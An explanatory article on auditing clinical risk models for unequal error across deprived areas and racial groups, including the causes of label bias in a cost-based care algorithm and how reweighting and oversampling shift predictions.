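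They measured the balanced error rate, the average of the false positive and false negative rates, which is 50% for guessing. They counted people as deprived if they lived in the most deprived quarter of the country on the Area Deprivation Index, in the most deprived three tenths of the state on the same index, or in the bottom quarter of homes on HOUSES. HOUSES was available only for the ageing study. The table shows how much higher, in relative terms, the balanced error rate was for deprived people than for everyone else.

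| Model | Ageing study, national index | Ageing study, state index | Ageing study, HOUSES | County records, national index | County records, state index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8% | 30% | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Logistic regression | 34% | 16% | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| Support vector machine | 7% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Naïve Bayes | 35% | 7% | 18% | 6% | −6% |

The error rate was higher for deprived people in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was on the county records, where naïve Bayes, a simple model that treats each input as independent evidence, had an error rate of 34% for people in the state's most deprived areas and 36% for everyone else. The 20 comparisons reuse the same two groups of people, so they are much weaker evidence than 19 separate studies would be.

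The size of the gap depended heavily on the index. In the ageing study, the state index gave the largest gap for the random forest but the smallest for naïve Bayes. One reason is that the indices identify different people as disadvantaged. Of the people in the bottom quarter on HOUSES, only 12% lived in areas the national index classed as deprived, and 40% in areas the state index classed as deprived.

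Chance is another reason. Only 129 people in the ageing study lived in nationally deprived areas. Liu and colleagues tested the models on 30% of participants, so the test set included only about 39 people from these areas, roughly 10 of them with dementia. The random forest's balanced error rate for this group was 33%, with an interval from 18% to 49%, compared with 30% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues nevertheless label nearly all the differences they found as statistically significant, including some of less than half a percentage point. They probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same test patients as separate observations, which makes almost any difference look significant.

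The gap also ran in opposite directions for men and women. With HOUSES as the measure, the random forest's error rate in the ageing study was 38% for deprived men and 27% for other men, but 28% for deprived women and 33% for other women. Averaging the two sexes leaves only a small gap because these differences partly cancel.

The balanced error rate also doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. A higher rate in deprived areas could mean more missed dementia, more false alarms or both, and these affect patients differently. The researchers could not test whether predicted risks were right for the general population, because they chose comparison patients to match the ages of those with dementia. As a result, 37% of people in the larger sample had dementia, compared with 3% of people in the full county records.

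Razzano (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* that an older audit of an asthma model found a balanced error rate 1.35 times as high for children in the lowest quarter on the HOUSES index as for other children.

### A lower AUC that may be chance

Frosch, Hasler and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Multilevel Model to Identify Patients at Risk for Delay*, built a model to predict which cancer patients would wait more than 60 days to start treatment. They used the records of 6,409 patients at a Philadelphia cancer centre, a quarter of whom waited that long. They measured neighbourhood deprivation with the Yost Index, which combines census figures.

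| Test patients | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.713 | 0.679 to 0.745 |
| Most disadvantaged fifth of neighbourhoods | 0.665 | 0.563 to 0.757 |
| Black | 0.641 | 0.554 to 0.723 |
| White, not Hispanic | 0.732 | 0.691 to 0.769 |

The model ranked patients from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods less well than patients as a whole, but the intervals overlap almost completely. The researchers tested the model on a fifth of the patients, so the disadvantaged group had only about 160 people, about 40 of whom had a delay. The result is consistent with either no gap or a serious one. The table also understates any real difference between neighbourhoods, because the disadvantaged patients are included in the overall figure.

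The evidence for a racial gap is somewhat stronger. Two groups' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is significant, so it is better to calculate an interval for the gap itself. The table's figures give a gap of 0.09 between White and Black patients, with a rough interval from zero to 0.18, which is just short of significance.

Adding neighbourhood data made no difference to the model's overall AUC, which was 0.714 without it. The study excluded patients who had not started treatment within a year, so it can't show whether the model would identify those with the longest delays.

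Some comparisons find no gap. Razzano's review includes a model from the health system Kaiser Permanente that predicts which patients have trouble affording food, housing or other basics. In a separate set of 2,820 members, it performed about equally well across racial and ethnic groups. But its overall AUC was only 0.68, so its accuracy was moderate for every group.

### Forecasts for whole counties

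Some health models predict an area's case count instead of one patient's risk. During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected such forecasts from more than 50 research groups, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used them in its official communications. In *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2024) checked the weekly case forecasts of 36 models for 3,067 counties from July 2020 to October 2022.

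Each forecast consisted of seven quantiles. If the 90% quantile is 100 cases, the model gives a 90% chance of 100 cases or fewer. The audit scored each quantile with the pinball loss:

- if cases exceed the forecast: quantile × (cases − forecast)
- if cases fall short of it: (1 − quantile) × (forecast − cases)

For this 90% quantile, 120 actual cases give a loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, while 80 cases give 0.1 × 20 = 2. The researchers averaged the loss over the seven quantiles and divided it by the county's population. They then used regression to relate the result to the county's racial make-up, adjusting for its state, the share of residents over 65, some common illnesses, the phase of the pandemic and the type of model.

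With the White share of the population as the baseline, a larger Hispanic share was associated with higher error (a coefficient of +21.6%), a larger Black share with slightly lower error (−2.4%), and a larger Asian share with much lower error (−48.5%). Abrar and colleagues interpret these coefficients as the change in error for each extra percentage point of the population. That can't be right, because a Hispanic share ten points higher would then multiply the error by seven, and one fifty points higher would multiply it by about 18,000.

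The coefficients make more sense as a comparison between a county with no residents from a group and one made up entirely of that group. On that reading, a Hispanic share 10 percentage points higher is associated with an error about 2% higher. The regression used the square root of the loss, so the loss itself would be about 4% higher. The Asian coefficient is then a long extrapolation, because the average county is only 1.5% Asian.

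The pattern also changed across the study's seven phases of the pandemic. Between the first and fifth phases, the Hispanic coefficient fell from +102% to −8% and the Black coefficient fell from +113% to −43%. The Asian coefficient ranged from −89% to +387%. Audits of different phases could therefore have reached opposite conclusions.

The comparison between urban and rural counties is easier to interpret. Compared with large metropolitan areas, errors were 6.5% higher in rural and small-town counties and 2.7% higher in small and medium-sized metropolitan areas. The rural gap was 13% for forecasts one week ahead but 2% for those four weeks ahead.

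These gaps do not necessarily mean that the models were worse at forecasting for some places. A county with twice as many cases per person will usually have a larger error per person, even if its forecast is off by the same percentage, and the regression did not adjust for the number of cases. It also left out income, so the Hispanic coefficient may partly reflect poverty. The 1.5 million forecast errors come from the same 3,067 counties week after week, so the uncertainty is greater than the study's very narrow intervals suggest. Pinball loss also combines errors from forecasts that were too high and too low, although only low forecasts would leave a county short of hospital beds.

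### How far the audits agree

Grouping the results by the measure of error makes the pattern clearer.

| Measure | Model | Where it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted against observed risk | Heart disease, Cleveland | Deprived areas |
| | Heart disease, four communities | No consistent direction |
| | Readmission, Medicare formula | Low-income areas |
| | Emergency admission, Scotland | No clear gap |
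| False negative rate | Readmission, all tools | Higher-income areas |
| | Death from COPD, Glasgow | Deprived areas |
| False positive rate | Readmission, all tools | Low-income areas |
| | Death from COPD, Glasgow | Affluent areas |
| Balanced error rate | Dementia | Deprived areas, in 19 of 20 comparisons |
| AUC | Delay in cancer treatment | Deprived areas, perhaps by chance |
| Pinball loss | COVID-19 cases | Rural counties; by race, it varied |

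The audits that compared predicted with observed risk found either underprediction in deprived areas or no consistent gap. The bowel cancer model also underpredicted risk for European American patients in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. These are only a few studies, though, and researchers may be more likely to publish an audit that finds a gap.

Error rates aren't consistently higher in one type of neighbourhood than another, as expected, since they depend on how sick each group is and where the threshold is set. Saying only that a model "performs worse" in poor areas doesn't show whether it leads to too little care there, too much or neither.

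Few audits examine a model's performance in everyday use. The Pooled Cohort Equations and the readmission tools were in wide use, but researchers tested them on old records. The main exceptions are the Scottish admission score and the COVID-19 forecasts. The Glasgow model entered a clinical trial after it was checked, and a team of clinicians now reviews its results about once a month. The developers of a new version of the Scottish score also examined its performance by population group before its planned national launch, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*.

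Auditing a model in use is harder because the care it prompts can change the outcome. If doctors prevent admissions among patients with high scores, the scores will look too high. If they do this more often in affluent areas, the model will seem to overpredict there, even if its predictions would have been equally accurate everywhere without that care.

None of these audits measured whether patients in deprived areas received less care because of a model's errors. There is also little evidence more generally on what happens after a prediction. Razzano reviewed 17 studies that used machine learning to identify social risks, such as unstable housing, among low-income patients in US health systems. Only one evaluated a programme to help the patients it identified.

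## Why do models err more for some groups?

Six causes of a gap in prediction error are common, and several can operate at once.

| Cause | Typical sign | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records from the group | The gap shrinks as the training data grow | More records from the group |
| Missing or poorer data | More blanks in the group's records | Better recording |
| A predictor that means something different in the group | The predictor has a weaker or stronger link to the outcome there | Letting its effect vary by group |
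| A cause of illness that is not among the inputs | Predictions are too low for the group | Adding the cause, or a stand-in such as neighbourhood deprivation |
| An outcome that is harder to predict | Predictions are right on average, but the AUC is lower | New kinds of information about patients |
| Label bias | Often none, because the recorded outcome is itself wrong | A better outcome |

### Bias, variance and noise

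Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available inputs. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and no model that uses only those records can tell them apart. The other two parts of the error, bias and variance, depend on the model. Both describe what would happen if the same kind of model were trained many times, each time on a different sample of patients. Bias, in this purely technical sense, is the distance between the typical prediction and the best possible one. Variance is how much the predictions change from sample to sample.

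Suppose patients with certain inputs have a true risk of 20%, and the models predict 15% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. In squared error, the parts are:

- noise: 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16
- bias: (0.15 − 0.20)² = 0.0025
- variance: 0.05² = 0.0025

Nearly all of the squared error is noise, meaning chance variation in outcomes that remains even when a model predicts every patient's true risk. For patients with a true risk of 10%, the noise is 0.09. It can be higher in a sicker group, so that group can have a larger squared error even with the best possible model.

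The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and noise. A difference in variance often means that the data include too few records from one group. A difference in bias means that the type of model suits one group better, for example because risk rises with age in a straight line in one group and in a curve in the other. A more flexible model may fix that. If the noise differs, only new information about patients can equalise the errors without making the model less accurate than it could be for at least one group.

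Learning curves help to tell these apart. The auditor trains the model on a small random part of the data, then on larger parts, repeats this many times and plots each group's error against the number of training records, n. The curve usually follows a formula of this kind:

error = δ + α ÷ n^β

The first term, δ, is the error from noise and bias that would remain even with unlimited data. The second term shrinks as the number of training records grows. In the invented example below, a model has an error of 11% in better-off tracts and 15% in poor ones, where it has 400 training records. The table shows how more records would change the error under two explanations for this gap.

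| Records from poor tracts | Too few records: 10% + 100% ÷ √n | Uninformative records: 14% + 20% ÷ √n |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| 10,000 | 11.0% | 14.2% |

Collecting more records closes the gap in the first case but mostly wastes money in the second. Once a curve has levelled off, the auditor can try a more flexible model on the same data. Noise doesn't depend on the model, so if the gap shrinks, at least part of it was bias. If several very different models level off at the same gap, noise is the more likely explanation.

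Chen and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3% of the data and White patients made up 71%, so the number of records can't be the whole explanation. Some of the gaps between groups shrank as the training data grew.

The researchers then sorted the notes by topic to see where the groups differed most. Across ethnic groups, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among heart patients. A hospital deciding what else to record could start with cancer patients. But the smallest ethnic groups include few cancer patients, so their error rates could be extreme by chance.

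### Missing data: the asthma study

Poorer patients' records often have more gaps, partly because these patients see doctors less often. The asthma audit in Razzano's review also checked for such gaps. In a study of 590 children in Olmsted County, Minnesota, Mayo Clinic researchers had developed two models to predict which children would have an asthma flare-up within a year. One used naïve Bayes, and the other used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. In 2022 the researchers compared the models' errors for children in the bottom quarter of homes on the HOUSES index with those for other children.

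| | Naïve Bayes, poorest quarter | Naïve Bayes, others | Gradient boosting, poorest quarter | Gradient boosting, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 63% | 41% | 50% | 24% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 37% | 57% | 62% |
| Balanced error rate | 53% | 39% | 54% | 43% |

The balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter with naïve Bayes and 1.25 times as high with gradient boosting. Most of the gap came from missed flare-ups. The false negative rate was about 1.5 times as high with naïve Bayes and twice as high with gradient boosting.

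The poorest children's records were also less complete. In the training data, asthma severity was missing for 41% of them and 24% of the others. Smoking status was missing for 73% of the poorest and 38% of the others. Among children whose records met the criteria for asthma, 12% of the poorest had no diagnosis, compared with 9.8% of the others. One reason for the gaps may be that only 68% of families in the poorest quarter used the clinic's online portal, compared with 92% in the richest. Children whose families used it were more likely to have a result from a questionnaire on asthma control.

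These findings are based on very few children. The comparison covered only the 113 children in the test group with persistent asthma, 15 of whom were from the poorest quarter. Eight of the 15 had a flare-up. If naïve Bayes had correctly predicted one more of those eight, the ratio would have fallen from 1.35 to 1.19, and with two more it would have been 1.03. The difference in undiagnosed asthma, 4 of 34 children against 11 of 112, could easily be due to chance.

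The study also does not show that the missing data caused the errors. The researchers counted gaps in seven items, none of which is among the naïve Bayes model's five inputs, which include earlier flare-ups and medication. The gaps are better evidence that poor children's records are less complete in general.

*Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients and found significant differences by sex, race, ethnicity and language in whether the records contained a family history and how complete it was. A program that searches records for people with a family history of cancer will miss patients whose doctors never asked about it.

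### When the same entry means different things

Even a completed field can be less informative for one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied this in 77,836 adults in the south-eastern US, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a relative with bowel cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know, although they developed the disease more often.

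For White participants, a reported family history raised the ten-year odds of bowel cancer by 74% (an odds ratio of 1.74). For Black participants, it made no difference (an odds ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.29). A model without race used an intermediate odds ratio of 1.26 for everyone. It underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for White participants.

Adding race to the model, and letting the effect of family history vary by race, improved calibration for both groups. Black participants rose from 66% to 74% of the higher-risk half. Part of this improvement is unrelated to family history, because the new model also allowed for a higher risk among Black participants who reported no family history. The AUC barely changed, from 0.606 to 0.613.

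Zink and colleagues attribute the result mainly to underreporting, but underreporting alone can't explain it. If Black participants had a family history as often as White participants reported one, under 3% of the Black participants who reported none would actually have one. That would lower an odds ratio of 1.74 only to about 1.71. Some of the family histories that Black participants reported may also have been wrong, or the true link may be weaker for another reason.

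Medical devices can also make a model err more for some groups. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and vary in accuracy between racial groups. If an oximeter reads too high for some patients, a model that uses the reading will treat them as healthier than they are.

Some predictors mostly measure how often a person sees a doctor. The 2022 checklist by Wang and colleagues cites a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries, which are unlikely to cause strokes. People who use a lot of health care have more entries of every kind in their records, including stroke diagnoses. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer of these entries, which lowers their predicted risk even though missing entries are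 not a sign of good health.

### What the inputs leave out

A model can't account for a cause of illness that its inputs don't reflect. This is probably why the heart disease equations underpredicted risk in the disadvantaged areas of the Cleveland study.

Suppose patients with the same inputs have a risk of 10% in better-off tracts and 20% in poor ones, and 80% of them live in better-off tracts. A model that doesn't use the address predicts the average, 12%, for all of them, which is 8 points too low in the poor tracts. Doubling the whole sample would leave the prediction at 12%. Adding neighbourhood deprivation to the inputs would let the model predict 10% for the better-off tracts and 20% for the poor ones.

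That wouldn't help if the missing information varied within the tract. Suppose half of the patients in the poor tracts have a 5% risk and the other half a 35% risk, depending on whether anyone at home can help with their medicines. If the model predicts 20% for everyone, it is right on average and so well calibrated for these tracts, but it can't distinguish the two halves. Its AUC will be lower than where the records show who is at risk. Asking patients at discharge whether they have help at home might improve the predictions more than adding thousands of records.

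### Label bias: cost in place of need

All of this assumes that the records correctly show who had the event. The outcome a model learns to predict is called its "label", and label bias means that the recorded outcome differs from the true one more in some groups than in others. Chen and colleagues leave label bias out of their analysis. When it is present, a learning curve can level off at a very low error even though the model is predicting the wrong outcome.

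The best-known case is a care-management algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for its care programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

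The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

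An accurate prediction of cost was bound to underestimate Black patients' needs because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Their costs were higher for emergency visits and dialysis but lower for surgery and specialists. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people can still find it hard to get time off work or travel to a clinic. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination by doctors and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

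To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase came from the simulated swap, not from changing the label. The swap used patients' actual health in the following year, which isn't known in advance, so a real model would probably produce a smaller increase.

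The researchers tested the label separately by training three new models the same way, each on a different outcome. The table shows who was in the top 3% of scores for each model.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
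| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, and the selected patients still accounted for a large part of the costs. The doctors who made the final enrollment decisions corrected little of the imbalance. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

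Even the count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses and health records. If Black patients were less likely to get a diagnosis, the true gap in health was larger than the study found.

### What has changed since

The algorithm's developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the company tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

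The public response was less receptive. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019) reported that eight large health insurers declined to comment. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identified the algorithm as a product of the health services company Optum. Optum called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use information other than cost to choose patients.

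Some other developers have since checked their own products. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, began testing its risk models for racial bias, starting with Medicare patients. Researchers have also worked on the formulas that set Medicare payments, which have to predict spending. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) used data from 4.4 million people to test two ways of adjusting these formulas. Both met fairer spending targets for minority groups without worsening the overall fit. It is hard to say how many care-management products still predict cost, because most are proprietary.

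### Auditing against the wrong outcome

An auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions only with costs would have found almost no racial gap. A biased label can also reverse a gap. Suppose the true risk of an event is 20% in poor tracts, but a quarter of the events there are never recorded, so the recorded rate is 15%. The table shows what an audit of two models would find.

| Prediction for poor tracts | O/E ratio from the records | True O/E ratio |
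|---|---|---|
| 15%, from a model trained on these records | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 18%, from a model trained where records are better | 0.83 | 1.11 |

The audit would pass the first model, even though that model underpredicts risk by a quarter. It would show the second model overpredicting risk for poor tracts when the model actually underpredicts it, so a developer who corrected the model based on the audit would make its predictions worse.

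Learning curves can still hint that a label is flawed if the auditor has several possible labels to compare. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) used 1,024 patients from the care-management data to estimate, for each label, how many records a small network would need to learn the features of the high-risk patients of each race. With total cost as the label, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4, a sign that cost was selecting different kinds of patients. With chronic conditions as the label, the estimates did not differ significantly. Such a difference is a useful warning but not proof that a label is flawed, because a correct label can also select different kinds of patients if the groups have different illnesses.

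### Getting closer to the true outcome

The most direct remedy is to predict an outcome that depends less on access to care. Deaths are an obvious choice, since nearly all are registered. Laboratory results can show how severe a disease is, but only for patients who were tested. Avoidable hospital stays reflect need better than total cost does, though they also depend on whether a patient could see a doctor earlier.

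If the true outcome is too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, suggest collecting it for some patients. A hospital can do this through chart review, in which clinicians read the full records of a random sample of patients and decide whether each had the condition. The sample has to include patients without a recorded diagnosis, since the missing cases are among them, but chart review still can't identify illness in people who never came to the clinic. In earlier work by the Mayo Clinic team, diagnosis codes identified 31% of children with asthma, while programs that searched doctors' notes identified over 80%. The same approach could help with postpartum depression, which is often missing from health records.

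Leaving out some inputs can also help when no better label is available. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the synthetic care-management data to train two models to predict cost. One used 150 inputs and the other used 128, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. For every size of programme, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients. If two people have the same illnesses, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year but isn't necessarily sicker.

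This makes it harder to choose a remedy. Adding race improved the bowel cancer model, whose outcome was fairly reliable. But adding neighbourhood deprivation to a model that predicts cost could lower scores in poor areas even further if sick people there get less care.

When the true outcome is out of reach, a sensitivity analysis shows how much error in the label it would take to overturn a finding. The simplest version changes the recorded outcome for a small share of patients and measures the gap again, as *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) proposes. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, derive exact limits for several measures. They developed the method for criminal justice, where arrests stand in for crimes. If the records miss u events in a group, the true false negative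 rate lies between these two values:

- lowest: missed events ÷ (recorded events + u)
- highest: (missed events + u) ÷ (recorded events + u)

Here, a "missed event" is a recorded event in a patient the model did not flag. Suppose poor tracts had 150 recorded events and the model missed 60, or 40%, compared with 35% elsewhere. If another 50 events in poor tracts went unrecorded, the true rate there could be anywhere from 30% to 55%, which means it could be lower or higher than the rate elsewhere. Such wide ranges are common. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) tested many measures of fairness and found that realistic errors in the data could make the ranges too wide to be useful.

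The miss rate in poor tracts would fall below 35% only if at least 22 events went unrecorded and the model had flagged every one of those patients. That is unlikely, because people who rarely see a doctor usually get low scores. If the model missed more than 40% of the unrecorded events, the true gap is larger than the audit measured.

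## How do reweighting and oversampling work?

A developer trains a risk model by adjusting it until its total error on past patients is as small as possible. Reweighting and oversampling change how much each patient counts in that total. Neither method adds information about any patient, so they can help with only some causes of a gap in error between groups.

### Why a copy equals a weight of 2

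A loss is a number that measures how bad a single prediction was. For yes-or-no outcomes, most risk models use the log loss, where p is the predicted probability:

- if the event happened: −ln(p)
- if it did not: −ln(1 − p)

A patient who has the event after a prediction of 10% adds 2.30 to the total, but only 0.69 if the prediction was 50%. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all n patients. Weighted training first multiplies each patient's loss by a weight, as Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) write in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*:

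weighted loss = (1 ÷ n) × sum of (weight × loss)

Suppose three patients have identical inputs and one of them had the event. The model has to give all three the same predicted probability p, so their total loss is −ln(p) − 2 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is one third. If the patient with the event gets a weight of 2, the total becomes −2 ln(p) − 2 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is one half. Copying that patient's record instead gives the same total, because there are now four records, two of them with the event. In general, when a model has to give a group of patients the same prediction, the loss is smallest when that prediction equals the weighted share who had the event.

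Oversampling programs can't copy a record exactly 2.5 times, so they draw records at random, with replacement, until the group reaches the desired size and each record appears 2.5 times on average. Copies need more care than weights. Standard software treats each copy as a new patient, so it understates the uncertainty. If the developer copies records before setting aside the test patients, the same person can end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the model look better than it is.

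Another way to think about weights is that they make the training data stand in for a different population. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the standard formula:

weight = share in the target population ÷ share in the training data

The common schemes differ mainly in the target population, which in some cases doesn't exist anywhere.

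### Four schemes in one clinic

In the invented clinic, 2,000 of the 10,000 patients live in the most deprived tracts. The event occurred in 270 of them and in 800 of the other 8,000 patients. Suppose also that the census shows 30% of people in the clinic's area living in the deprived tracts, compared with only 20% of the clinic's patients. The table shows the weight each patient would get, scaled so that the weights always add up to 10,000.

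| Scheme | Deprived, event | Deprived, no event | Elsewhere, event | Elsewhere, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-balancing | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Kamiran-Calders | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| Census shares | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Oversampling by outcome | 4.67 | 0.56 | 4.67 | 0.56 |

**Group-balancing weights** give each group the same total influence:

weight = n ÷ (number of groups × patients in this group)

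Each patient in the deprived tracts gets a weight of 10,000 ÷ (2 × 2,000), or 2.5, so the 2,000 patients there count as 5,000. The 8,000 others also count as 5,000. The weighted data therefore represent a population in which half of the people live in deprived tracts.

**Kamiran-Calders weights**, named after the two computer scientists who proposed them, make group and outcome statistically independent. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the formula, which in words is:

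weight = (share in this group × share with this outcome) ÷ share with both

For patients in the deprived tracts who had the event, the weight is (0.2 × 0.107) ÷ 0.027, or 0.79. The 270 events in those tracts then count as 214, and the 800 elsewhere count as 856. Prevalence becomes 10.7% in both places, partly because the scheme gives less weight to patients who had the event in the deprived tracts, where the clinic's model already misses the largest share of events.

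That makes more sense for hiring than for health. If past employers turned down women because of their sex, a developer may well want to train a model as if men and women had been equally successful. In health data, a higher prevalence in one group often means its members really are sicker.

**Weights that match census shares** make the sample resemble the population in chosen respects. Survey researchers call the simplest version post-stratification. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* gives the example of data that are 70% female, used to study a population that is half female. Each woman gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 0.71, and each man 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or 1.67. In the clinic, the weight for the deprived tracts is 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 1.5.

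*Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (2020) describes a looser method, which accepts a range for each share instead of an exact figure. This helps when a developer wants to match many features at once, because post-stratification needs enough patients in every combination of features. *balance* (2023), a guide to a software package for weighting, points out this limit. Five levels of deprivation, six racial groups, eight age bands and two sexes make 480 combinations. The clinic would have about 21 patients per combination on average, and many combinations would have none.

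Post-stratification also assumes that the patients in each combination are a random sample of the residents. People who never see a doctor aren't in the records, so their share of the weight goes to neighbours who do. *Representative Pure Risk Estimation by Using Data from Epidemiologic Studies* (2022) therefore weights a research cohort to resemble a national survey on features that both record, including minority status, then adjusts the result to population totals.

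*Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) stresses that a patient's census weight depends on who else is in the data. If more people from the deprived tracts joined the clinic, each one's weight would fall, so the developer has to recalculate the weights whenever the training data change. National health surveys come with their own weights, but Oh (2026), in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, warns that developers who train models on these surveys often ignore the weights. Their checks for unequal performance then don't reflect the gaps in the population.

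**Oversampling by outcome** makes events as common as non-events in the training data. To reach that balance, each of the clinic's 1,070 events has to count 8.3 times as much as each of its 8,930 non-events. Developers do this because a model for a rare event can be right about nearly everyone by predicting that nobody will have it. Some developers get the same balance by undersampling, which here would discard 7,860 patients without the event.

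A popular variant called SMOTE creates synthetic patients instead of copies. It takes a patient who had the event, finds the five most similar patients who also had it, and creates a new patient at a random point between the first patient and one of those five. For example, it might create a 63-year-old with a blood pressure of 146 from a 60-year-old with 140 and a 70-year-old with 160. SMOTE works less well for yes-or-no inputs such as diabetes, since a patient can't be partway between having it and not having it.

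### How the weights move the predictions

An event with probability p has odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so a risk of 20% has odds of 0.25. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, or logit. Logistic regression, a common type of risk model, adds up the effects of a patient's inputs on this scale.

Among patients with the same inputs, weighting multiplies the number of events by one figure and the number of non-events by another. The odds therefore change by the ratio of the two weights. For Kamiran-Calders weights in the deprived tracts, the ratio is 0.79 ÷ 1.03, or 0.77. When the formula for the weights goes into this ratio, the group's size cancels out:

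weight of events ÷ weight of non-events = overall odds ÷ group's odds

Taking logarithms gives the shift in each group's log-odds:

shift = logit(overall prevalence) − logit(group prevalence)

- deprived tracts: logit(10.7%) − logit(13.5%) = −0.26
- elsewhere: logit(10.7%) − logit(10%) = +0.08

A logistic model that includes the group can reproduce this shift by changing the group's coefficient. Ionescu and colleagues note that the result is exact only in large samples, and only if the model has the right form and no penalty on its coefficients.

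After weighting, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 7.9% if they live in a deprived tract and 10.7% if they live elsewhere. If the clinic treats everyone with a score of at least 10%, patients in deprived tracts need a true risk of 12.6% to qualify, while patients elsewhere need 9.3%.

The smaller group shifts more because the overall prevalence is closer to the larger group's. The clinic's overall prevalence of 10.7% is 2.8 points from the prevalence in the deprived tracts but only 0.7 points from the prevalence elsewhere. If 8,000 patients lived in the deprived tracts and 2,000 elsewhere, and the prevalence in each place stayed the same, the shift would be −0.06 in the deprived tracts and +0.28 elsewhere. Ionescu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that also measured the extra missed cases. With prevalences of 13.5% and 10%, the sicker group's shift was −0.26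 when it made up a fifth of the sample and −0.16 when the groups were equal in size. With prevalences of 10% and 7% and the sicker group in the majority, its shift was only −0.07.

The same reasoning applies to the other schemes. Group-balancing and census weights weight events and non-events in a group equally, so the ratio is 1 and they cause no such shift. Oversampling by outcome raises everyone's predicted log-odds by 2.12. The next table shows the predictions of two simple models, one that gives every patient the same risk and one whose only input is the group. The true risks are 13.5% in the deprived tracts and 10% elsewhere.

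| Scheme | Same risk for everyone | With the group: deprived | With the group: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 10.7% | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Group-balancing | 11.8% | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Kamiran-Calders | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Census shares | 11.1% | 13.5% | 10.0% |
| Oversampling by outcome | 50.0% | 56.6% | 48.1% |

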